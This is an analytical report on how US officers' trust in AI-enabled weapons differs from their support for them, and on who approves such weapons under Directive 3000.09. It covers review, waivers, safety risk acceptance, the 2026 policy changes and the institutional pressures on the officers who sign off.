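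There is little evidence from non-Western militaries. Lushenko mentions research on Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI, but says that it is more descriptive than experimental and does not specifically address the trust needed to work with machines. He also cites a survey about autonomous weapons that included Brazil and China, but its respondents were members of the public. It is therefore unknown whether officers in the Chinese or Indian armed forces, for example, would show the same gap.

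### Ground troops choosing between aircraft

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a survey of about 450 US ground personnel. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct airstrikes from the ground, and the others were joint fires observers, who supply information about targets. The survey asked them to choose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in various combat scenarios instead of giving a rating. Macdonald and Schneider ran it from 2014 to early 2015 and published the full research in 2019.

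Almost 90% preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Human pilots flew the uncrewed aircraft from a distance, so the result concerns remote control more than AI.

Macdonald and Schneider also use "trust" unusually, to mean willingness to use an uncrewed aircraft for a mission. They use "confidence" to mean the belief that the aircraft can complete it. Their "confidence" is therefore close to "trust" in the war college surveys, and their "trust" is closer to "support". They looked for the level of confidence at which troops become willing to use a drone, but could not find one. They were concerned with troops who believe that a machine works but will not use it, which is the opposite of the problem in the Bulletin.

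Respondents who had directed armed drones in combat were not significantly more likely to prefer them than those who had not. Respondents who had more contact with drone pilots were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

Drone crews and other military specialists disputed the findings. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) note that the observers are not certified to direct airstrikes, and that roughly half of the Marine Corps controllers are crew members of conventional aircraft, which could bias them against drones. Macdonald and Schneider also used a snowball sample, in which respondents typically recruit one another, so the 90% figure may not represent all controllers.

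Anderson and colleagues mainly object that troops used drones heavily in the situations where they supposedly did not want them. More than 70% of Reaper drone strikes during the fight against the Islamic State group in Sirte, Libya, were "danger close", meaning that friendly forces were near enough to be at significant risk of injury. Some strikes landed within 25 metres of them. Anderson and colleagues also argue that if troops had merely tolerated drones, the drones' share of strikes should have levelled off or fallen as more crewed fighters arrived. Instead, it rose from about 7% in 2015 to 9% in 2016.

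This is good evidence that controllers were willing to use drones, but weaker evidence that they preferred them. Anderson and colleagues explain that much of the fighting had moved into cities, where a drone's small missile could hit an enemy without killing friendly troops or trapped civilians nearby. A controller might want a pilot overhead and still call for the drone because its weapon is safer. Attitudes may also have changed after the survey ended in early 2015. A preference stated in a survey is therefore a poor guide to what people will rely on.

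### What each study can show

The table sets out what each study of military personnel measured, and whether that is enough to reveal a gap between support and trust.

| Study | Who took part | What it measured | Can it show the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin survey, 2023 | US war college officers | Trust and support | Yes |
| Lushenko, conjoint experiment | Nearly 100 US war college officers | Trust | No |
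| Brookings, cadet extension | Nearly 500 US cadets | Trust | No |
| Lushenko and Sparrow | US cadets | Trust, and apparently support | Possibly |
| Lushenko, chaplain survey | US Army chaplains | Legitimacy of drone strikes, and support for them | No, it shows a different gap |
| Turunen and Keinonen | 134 Finnish officers | Acceptability and reliance, for different uses of AI | No |
| Galliott and colleagues | Australian cadets | Openness to autonomous systems, perceived risks | Not directly |
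| Miron and colleagues | 43 serving personnel, plus nine focus groups | Ethical principles for human augmentation | No |
| Macdonald and Schneider | About 450 US ground personnel | Choice between crewed and uncrewed aircraft | No |

Lushenko ran or co-wrote every US study in the table except the one on ground personnel. His access to officers has produced data that few others could collect, but the evidence for the gap therefore depends heavily on his questions and samples. The Finnish survey is the best independent check on part of his account. It asked different questions in a different army and found strong support for military AI alongside conditional trust, but it did not measure the gap between the two.

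## Who signs off on an AI-enabled weapon, and what does the signature certify?

US forces may not field a weapon until the required officials have approved it, and a survey answer has no formal effect on that decision. Lawyers review whether the weapon is lawful, testers assess how well it works, and acquisition officials accept the risk of accidents. Some autonomous weapons also need review by top Pentagon officials. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Pentagon's safety standard requires any of these people to certify that the weapon's operators trust it.

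### Which weapons need senior review

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
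- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming a drone's radio link.

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it would therefore be exempt from senior review. If engineers adapted the gun to fire at people, it would need that review. A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them by itself would need it too.

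A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review only if it changes substantially. The change might be to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. Giving the tank-hunting drone a sharper camera might not require a new review, but training it to attack trucks probably would.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, so a drone like the Altius could qualify if its operator always makes the final decision to attack. Commanders need specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. Such a drone could attack without a human decision, so the safeguard is a rule that people must follow.

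An attack can also stop being clearly semi-autonomous during a mission. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks. The formation counts as a "specific target group" that a person has selected, so the attack is semi-autonomous. Before the drones arrive, the tanks scatter for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets that a person chose.

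The armed service or agency developing a weapon submits it for senior review if it needs one, and can ask a working group of Pentagon staff for advice. The directive also calls for acquisition rules requiring officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from this review. That decision can matter as much as the review itself, because senior approvers may never see a weapon that the service has classed as exempt.

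The public knows little about how often senior review happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about later cases, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The number may be low partly because the directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. Michael Horowitz, the official who worked on the 2023 revision, explained this limit to Breaking Defense (2023), which noted that even the most advanced US autonomous weapons were then still experimental.

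### What the senior approvers check

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, which begins once the early design work is complete, and three before fielding.

| Official | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Yes | No |
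| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | No | Yes |

The vice chairman is the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, and the three under secretaries are civilians, so only one serving officer gives formal approval in a senior review. Many other officers write requirements, run tests and prepare the evidence.

Before development, the approvers examine the design and the plans for testing it. They verify that:

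- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area that they intend, or else break off or ask for further instructions;
- the design and the planned way of using the weapon take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design minimises failures, including those that result from tampering and cyberattacks;
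- the test plans cover realistic conditions and what an enemy might do;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, the approvers need evidence from the finished weapon. Tests must have assessed its performance and reliability in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and an easily understood interface, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. The military must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. If the weapon uses AI, the approvers also check at both stages that it is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

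The directive sets no minimum performance score. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, but it does not define "sufficient". The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational testing office, decides whether tests have met that standard for weapons the office oversees. An individual approver or operator may not share the confidence that the institution draws from test results. An approver could accurately confirm that the tests were realistic while suspecting that an enemy will soon learn to fool the weapon.

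### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies even to weapons that are exempt from senior review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, it requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. The briefing quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

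Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars in a stretch of desert. She has checked that no civilian radar operates there, and she limits the mission to one hour. The drone loses radio contact, finds a radar and attacks it. No person approved the choice of that particular radar, but the commander had decided where, when and against what kind of target to use force. The senior approvers could regard that as enough human judgment over a desert but too little over a city, where an airport might emit a similar signal.

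NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a Pentagon official who said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. An officer who believed it did might support an autonomous weapon, assuming that a person would consent to every attack.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service emphasises that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. The two readings are compatible because the policy allows these weapons only after the required officials approve them, and no such approval is publicly known.

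### Waivers for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any of the four approvers. The directive does not define "urgent". The waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, operator training and legal review still apply. A weapon fielded under a waiver should have test results and a legal opinion, but the top officials need not have weighed them together.

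A 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of each waiver in writing within 30 days. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

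The law gives Congress information but no power to block a waiver in advance. If the deputy secretary issued one on 1 March, forces could use the weapon that week and the committees might not learn of the waiver until 31 March. Two other laws require the secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 law added legal reviews to the annual report.

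### Who accepts the risk of an accident

Directive 3000.09 also requires developers to follow the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. The current revision is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), Change 1 to the standard. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) set out the basic method, in which engineers identify a hazard, reduce it where they can, and rate the remaining risk by the severity and likelihood of an accident.

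An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, and "critical" if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A "marginal" accident could cause someone to miss a day or more of work, and a "negligible" one would do less harm. The categories also cover financial loss and environmental damage. The table shows how severity and probability combine into one of four risk levels.

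| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who must accept it. Slides from NDIA (2015), a US defence industry association, quote the Pentagon's acquisition rules of that year. The programme manager accepted low and medium risks. Serious risks required acceptance at the level of the programme executive officer, who typically oversees several programmes, and high risks went to the service's top acquisition official. Acceptance had to come before the programme exposed anyone to the hazard, so the rule could apply to both tests and fielding.

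For serious and high risks, a "user representative" must also formally concur before anyone accepts the risk, according to the standard as excerpted on AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition. The standard defines this representative as a command or agency acting at the same level as the official who accepts the risk. The rule gives the weapon's users something close to a veto, but a general's staff might concur on behalf of sergeants who have never seen the weapon.

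The estimated probability of an accident helps determine who must accept the risk. In an invented example, an armed ground robot sometimes loses track of its position and could turn its gun towards friendly soldiers. This could kill someone, so the hazard is catastrophic. Engineers rate the probability as remote, which makes the risk serious, so a programme executive officer must accept it and the user representative must concur. After a software update, the engineers change the rating to improbable, which lowers the risk to medium. The programme manager can now accept it without the user representative's concurrence.

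Requiring fewer signatures for smaller risks is sensible if the new estimate is right. But if the estimate is too optimistic, the users lose their formal say over a hazard that could still kill them.

These estimates are particularly difficult for software, because engineers usually have no long record of similar failures. The standard's assessment therefore also depends on how much control the software has. Software that autonomously controls a potentially deadly function needs the most rigorous analysis and testing. If that work is incomplete, the programme must treat the risk as high, and the service's top acquisition official decides whether to accept it.

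Acceptance is also valid only for a given configuration of the system and a given operating environment, according to other NDIA slides. Accepting the robot's risks in a desert would not cover its use in snow. After fielding, accident reports and feedback from users may show that a risk is greater than engineers had thought. If so, someone must accept the revised risk. Operators who report their experience therefore have a formal way to inform the approvers.

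### What the legal review covers

The armed services must arrange a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. Lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. For weapons that need senior review, they complete a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel.

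The legal review determines whether forces can lawfully acquire the weapon for its intended use. Commanders must still judge whether each later attack is lawful. The review also does not certify that the weapon works well, so a missile that usually fails to launch may be legal. Performance becomes a legal matter when it affects whom the weapon hits, because the law of war forbids weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military target.

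### Does anyone formally record operators' trust?

The table compares what each signature certifies.

| Signature | Legality | Performance | Acceptable risk | Operators' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review before development | Preliminary review complete | Test plans in place | Design minimises failures | No |
| Senior review before fielding | Full review complete | Assessed in realistic conditions | Safety measures in place | No |
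| Legal review | Yes | Only where it affects legality | No | No |
| Safety risk acceptance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Certificate of operator training | No | No | No | No |

The last row concerns operators most directly. Under the directive, the services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon lawfully and with care. Suppose forty soldiers pass the course for a new armed drone, and thirty of them tell their instructor that they would rather not take it into combat. The service could issue the same certificate it would if all forty were eager to use the drone.

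The user representative can also concur without trusting the weapon. Concurrence means that the users' side accepts a particular risk of accidents, and a representative might accept it because the alternative is to face an enemy without the weapon. Operators would also have good reason to distrust a drone that was very safe for its crew but useless at finding tanks, yet nobody would need to ask their representative to concur, because the drone would pose no serious safety risk.

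Directive 3000.09 does not appear to prevent a service from recording how much soldiers trust a weapon. The service could ask the soldiers who took part in operational testing how reliable they expect the weapon to be in each set of conditions, and attach their answers to the approval request. Giving operators a veto would be harder to justify, since they can distrust a reliable system. But if the soldiers' estimates were far below the test results, the approvers would know to check whether the soldiers had misunderstood the weapon or the testers had missed a fault.

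### How the rules are changing in 2026

In NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. By early December it had apparently published no new text, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon could have issued a replacement without publishing it, but the law would still require the defense secretary to inform the congressional defense committees.

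The White House set two aims for the new policy that may conflict. It told national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defined reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, which is close to what someone who trusts a weapon believes about it. The memorandum also required officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. The Pentagon's deadline for rewriting its approval directive fell a month earlier, before the methods for producing much of the evidence were due.

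Gallego, the Democratic senator from Arizona, raised a similar concern in his letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He asked six questions about the revision, with answers due by 26 June. Besides friendly fire, they covered:

- whether adversaries might cause incidents deliberately to cost the United States its access to foreign bases;
- how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation;
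- how it would protect civilians in countries that host US forces;
- whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory;
- which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm.

He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week. None of his questions asked whether operators trusted the weapons.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes draft legislation that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The legislation would make the existing review process a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising a directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to stop an attack and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

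The supervision requirement could be hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons may be most useful where an enemy has cut communications, which is also where an operator cannot supervise them. It is unclear from Liang's account whether a drone would comply if it allowed supervision in normal conditions but continued its mission after losing contact.

The Senate draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This provision would probably do the most to bring operators' doubts to approvers, because it would collect evidence from the field after approvers had signed. The draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office more to check, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought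 it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

### The new Pentagon offices

Hegseth has meanwhile changed who manages drones at the Pentagon, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. His memo of 29 June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), puts a new manager in charge of developing and buying small and medium-sized drones, ground robots, most uncrewed vessels and the software that makes them autonomous. The manager does not control existing major acquisition programmes.

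The manager decides whether these programmes may move from one stage of acquisition to the next, sets their safety certification standards and oversees their operational tests. The manager also decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. Putting these powers in one office could help an operator with doubts, because it is clear who can stop the weapon. But the official responsible for delivering drones quickly also oversees the tests that might delay them.

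Hegseth's memo does not mention senior review, so the manager's approval appears to be needed in addition to the approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy but must coordinate with the manager on any rules about unmanned systems. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, the same official who can waive senior review. The deputy secretary could therefore face pressure to deliver drones quickly and be asked to waive a review that delays them.

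Hegseth has also tried to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, through a November memo that aims to reform the Pentagon's lengthy processes for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons may already be exempt from senior review, because they defend bases or vehicles by firing at equipment and an operator supervises them. For those that are exempt, the ordinary acquisition process is the main check before fielding.

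The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, may eventually bring buyers and users closer together, but it is not yet a permanent command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating a command of this kind requires legislation, although the officials planning it wrote that Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress did not act.

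The command's approved mission is to work with the armed forces and industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the army or navy. If it both buys drones and prepares forces to use them, its leaders may hear operators' complaints sooner than a separate acquisition office would. They would also have a stronger interest in showing that the drones work.

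### British rules and an international declaration

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. It covers AI across British defence, including advisory software that probably falls outside the directive.

Under JSP 936, each of the main organisations within British defence appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees its AI's compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. This officer has a continuing responsibility for the organisation's use of AI, whereas the senior approvers in the US system examine individual weapons at two points. That continuity may make it easier to act on problems that appear after fielding.

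One British principle requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, which resembles the US requirement for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. On autonomous weapons, the ministry's policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase. The UK must also review the legality of new weapons under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. Neither the principle of understanding nor the legal review requires a record of whether operators trust the system.

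The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, goes further than Directive 3000.09 on training. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, but 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

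Directive 3000.09 requires training for operators and commanders, but not for the four senior approvers. Training would help the approvers question a favourable test report, but would not necessarily make them trust the weapon more.

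## Why would an officer approve a weapon they do not trust?

The main US rules do not require the people who sign for a weapon to certify that they trust it, so an officer with doubts can approve one honestly. One sound reason to do so is that the weapon may still be better than the one it would replace. Other reasons are institutional, such as orders to move quickly or reluctance to be the only person who objects. No published study appears to have tested these explanations on real approvals of AI-enabled weapons. The evidence comes from attitude surveys, Pentagon memos and a study of routine Army paperwork.

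### When approval is reasonable

A hypothetical officer, Colonel Okafor, decides which weapons may defend an overseas base against attack drones. The base's current gun stops 50 of every 100 incoming drones. A company offers an AI-enabled interceptor, a small aircraft that finds drones and rams them. It stopped 70 of 100 in tests, but it can mistake a friendly helicopter for a drone. The testers expect it to bring down one helicopter for every 1,000 drones that attack.

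Suppose that one in ten drones that get through kills a person, and that each helicopter carries four people. For every 100 drones, the interceptor lets 20 fewer through than the gun, which saves two lives. It also kills an average of 0.4 people in helicopters, so it saves 1.6 lives on balance.

Okafor does not trust the testers' estimate. They flew few helicopters, always in clear weather, and she suspects that the true risk is three times as high. The interceptor would then kill an expected 1.2 people in helicopters but still save 0.8 lives on balance. If she cares only about the total number of deaths, she should choose it over the gun, even though she expects it to perform worse than the testers estimated. The gun would be the better choice only if the interceptor hit more than one helicopter per 200 drones, which is five times the testers' estimate.

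The table shows how the answer changes with her beliefs and with the place she is defending.

| Assumption | Lives saved from drones | Lives lost in aircraft | Balance per 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers are right | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 saved |
| The helicopter risk is three times as high | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 saved |
| The risk is three times as high and the interceptor stops only 55 drones | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 lost |
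| The testers are right, but the aircraft at risk are airliners carrying 150 people | 2.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 lost |

In the third row, Okafor also doubts that the interceptor will stop as many drones as it did in tests, and she should refuse it. In the last row, she should refuse it even if she trusts the test report completely. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that defending a base in the United States is very different from defending one in the Middle East, and that some US bases are near large cities and airports.

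Okafor can also approve the interceptor with limits, and her distrust is a reason to do that rather than withhold approval. Suppose half the drones arrive while friendly helicopters are flying. She could allow the interceptor to attack only when no helicopter is in the air, and use the gun the rest of the time. The base would stop 60 drones in 100, saving one life compared with the gun alone, without risking any helicopters. Unrestricted use would save 1.6 lives if the testers are right but only 0.8 if her own estimate is right, so the limits are better only if she is right.

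The arithmetic leaves out things an officer may reasonably care about. It counts a death from an enemy drone and a death from the base's own weapon as equally bad, and assumes the enemy will not adapt. Lushenko cites a Joint Staff analyst who thinks operators find it hard to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive enemy, which may erode their trust. More testing might not remove that doubt, but the same doubt may apply to the old gun too.

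If officers reason as Okafor does, their support for a new weapon should rise when the existing one gets worse, even if their trust in the new one stays the same. Researchers could test this by describing the same interceptor to every officer and varying whether the existing gun stops 30, 50 or 65 drones. Lushenko's 2023 survey found that officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it, but it did not vary the alternative to the AI. His suggestion that officers wanted faster attacks fits this explanation, because speed can be worth having even from a machine that makes mistakes.

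### The cost of waiting

Pentagon officials argue that waiting for certainty is dangerous too. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), Adam Scher, spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, defended a policy of "treating administrative delay as risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time". The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) also treats the danger to bases as urgent. Neither Scher nor Hegseth estimated how many casualties slow approvals had caused.

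The argument is sound in principle, and Okafor's base shows when it should prevail. Suppose 100 drones attack each month. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the testers are right about the risk to helicopters and a 20% chance that the risk is ten times as high as they estimate, in which case the interceptor would kill two more people a month than it saves. Approving it now should save about 0.9 lives a month on average.

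A month-long trial would show whether the interceptor is safe. If she keeps it out of use until the trial ends, she gives up the 0.9 lives it would be expected to save that month. Using it afterwards only if it proved safe would raise the expected saving to about 1.3 lives a month. Waiting therefore saves more lives than immediate use if the attacks last four months or longer, and fewer if they last three months or less. If the trial can run while the interceptor is defending the base, she should approve it at once and review the decision after a month.

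### Orders and policy from above

An order to move faster can lead officers to approve a weapon they still distrust. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth told senior leaders that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals people intend for it, but Hegseth did not define the word.

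Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing and certification. This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, or treating the testing rules as obstacles. The second reading seems more natural, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09, which requires senior review of some autonomous weapons, is Pentagon policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

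The strategy also gives officials a reason to deploy AI quickly. Leaders of seven priority projects must report each month on how fast they are deploying it, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office ranks other projects by "speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems contribute to missions. Operators who don't use an unreliable system would therefore hurt its chances of funding, but this would also give its managers a reason to press them to use it. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days, so the people in charge could hear their doubts sooner.

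Hegseth applied similar pressure to individual approvals in a counter-drone memo dated 28 September and released on 2 October. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), it includes these rules:

- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and the requester must notify the defense secretary's office if they do not act within 30 days.
- Anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must explain the denial in writing to the task force.
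- The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials should give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November, mainly to change how officials route legal reviews. Vincent reports that it tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

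These rules put a greater burden on officials who refuse a weapon. That could tip a doubtful officer towards approval, particularly because the task force that receives the explanations also has a stake in delivering the weapons. According to MeriTalk, the task force can approve up to $50 million per initiative to speed up their deployment. But the Pentagon's safety standard already required officials to formally accept the risks of fielding a weapon, so recording the risks of refusing one could make the comparison fairer. Officers can also set out their doubts in a written refusal. The memo does not authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or service members. Conditional approval would suit a case like Okafor's.

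If orders are the reason officers support weapons they do not trust, approvals should rise after such a memo but trust should not. The AI strategy and the counter-drone memo date from 2026, so neither can explain the answers officers gave in October 2023. The counter-drone rules also cover weapons with and without AI, so a rise in approvals would not by itself show how officers treat AI. A rise could also mean the old process had delayed good weapons.

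### Fear of falling behind rivals

An officer may approve a weapon they distrust because an enemy is about to have something similar. This can be a sound reason if the enemy's progress makes the existing weapon less effective. Suppose a rival builds faster drones, so that Okafor's gun stops only 30 in 100 while the interceptor still stops 70. Choosing the interceptor over the gun now saves four lives per 100 drones instead of two, before counting the helicopters. She trusts the interceptor no more than before but has a better reason to approve it. If the rival only buys an interceptor of its own, none of her figures change, and copying the purchase would not protect her base.

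Fear of falling behind a rival should therefore raise officers' support for a weapon without changing their trust in it. Lushenko's two studies at the war colleges give mixed evidence about the effect on trust, and neither shows whether such fear raises support. Researchers could test both predictions by varying what they tell officers a rival has built, then asking them to rate their trust in the weapon and their support for it.

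### Certifying what one knows to be untrue

The best evidence on how institutional pressure affects what officers sign comes from a study unrelated to AI. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examined how US Army officers report compliance with routine requirements such as mandatory training. Wong and Gerras, both Army War College professors and former Army officers, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two training bases, staff officers at the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders.

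They began with requirements that officers could not possibly meet. A 2002 study at the college had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Reporting a failure was rarely an acceptable option, so officers had to choose which tasks to do properly and which only to report as done. Many began by denying that they had ever made a false report. After about 20 minutes, they usually started to hint at something else, and then to give examples:

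- A nine-man squad had its "smartest dude" take an online course nine times, once for each member.
- A captain reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move.
- Officers signed forms recording counselling sessions that had never taken place.
- American commanders rated partner forces as less ready when they arrived in a country and more ready when they were about to leave.
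- A captain falsified a lieutenant's distance from a bomb blast on a brain-injury report, so that the unit would not lose a leader in the middle of a handover.

Wong and Gerras conclude that officers lie "in the routine performance of their duties". They attribute this partly to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer who has signed many pointless forms comes to treat a signature as a way to get through the bureaucracy. Distance also makes lying easier: most officers would be very uncomfortable falsely telling a superior face to face that their unit had finished training, but would find it easier to make the same claim by ticking a box on a checklist.

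The study does not show how common false reports are. Wong and Gerras do not report using a random sample or say how many officers admitted to lying. They focus on the Army, although they believe the problem affects the whole US military. They also acknowledge that it may have existed in most large bureaucracies "since time immemorial", and cite a 1970 War College study that found inaccurate reporting throughout the Army.

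These findings may not apply to weapon approvals. Many of the officers lied because they thought a requirement was trivial, and some insisted that they reported accurately when lives or important decisions depended on it. Few would consider the approval of an armed drone trivial. But some of the false reports, such as the brain-injury report and the ratings of partner forces, concerned serious matters.

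The other difference is that officers can approve a weapon they doubt without lying. If Okafor certifies that the interceptor passed its tests, and it did, her statement is true whatever she thinks of the tests. Wong and Gerras's findings would apply more directly if she certified a test that nobody had run, or if operators reported completing training they had skipped. False reports from subordinates could then lead an honest approver to trust a weapon.

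Army leaders did not reject the study. Army Secretary John McHugh called for a "holistic view" of training requirements, according to Army Times (2015). Colonel John Vermeesch, deputy director of the Army's ethics centre, agreed that leaders might need to admit that a unit could achieve only 85% of a task. He believed the Army would not punish anyone for telling the truth. Some officers in the study thought otherwise, and one described colleagues as "vultures" who would turn on whoever admitted a shortfall.

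The Army later removed some of the requirements that Wong and Gerras had used as examples. *Prioritizing Efforts-Readiness and Lethality* (U.S. Army, 2018) stopped requiring soldiers to complete a travel-risk form before leave. *Army secretary releases reduction requirement memos to improve readiness* (U.S. Army) describes an update that ended a rule on collecting feedback from colleagues. Army Secretary Mark Esper said Army-directed training had grown from about five days a year in the 1980s to 42, according to Federal News Network's *To free up money and time, Army steadily cutting mandatory training*. A more recent revision cut mandatory training tasks from 24 to 17, according to MilitarySpot.

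Fewer requirements should give officers fewer reasons to lie, but it is unclear whether the study prompted these cuts and whether reporting became more honest. Some cuts may also do harm. The courses affected by a later round include law-of-war training, which covers basic battlefield ethics (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

### Careers tied to delivery

An officer who cares about promotion may have more to lose from delaying a weapon they distrust than from approving it. A delay is visible immediately, and everyone knows who was responsible for delivering the weapon, whereas a fault may appear only years later, after the officer has moved to another post. Hegseth's AI strategy could strengthen this incentive, because it calls for "single accountable leaders" and "aggressive timelines". The strategy could also weaken the incentive if those leaders stay long enough to answer for the weapon's failures.

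Wong and Gerras found that competition between officers encouraged false reports. An officer who told the truth looked worse than colleagues who had done no better. One officer described the fear of being the only company commander to report 85% when all the others had reported full compliance. Another said that people who wanted a long career tried to "appease the person above".

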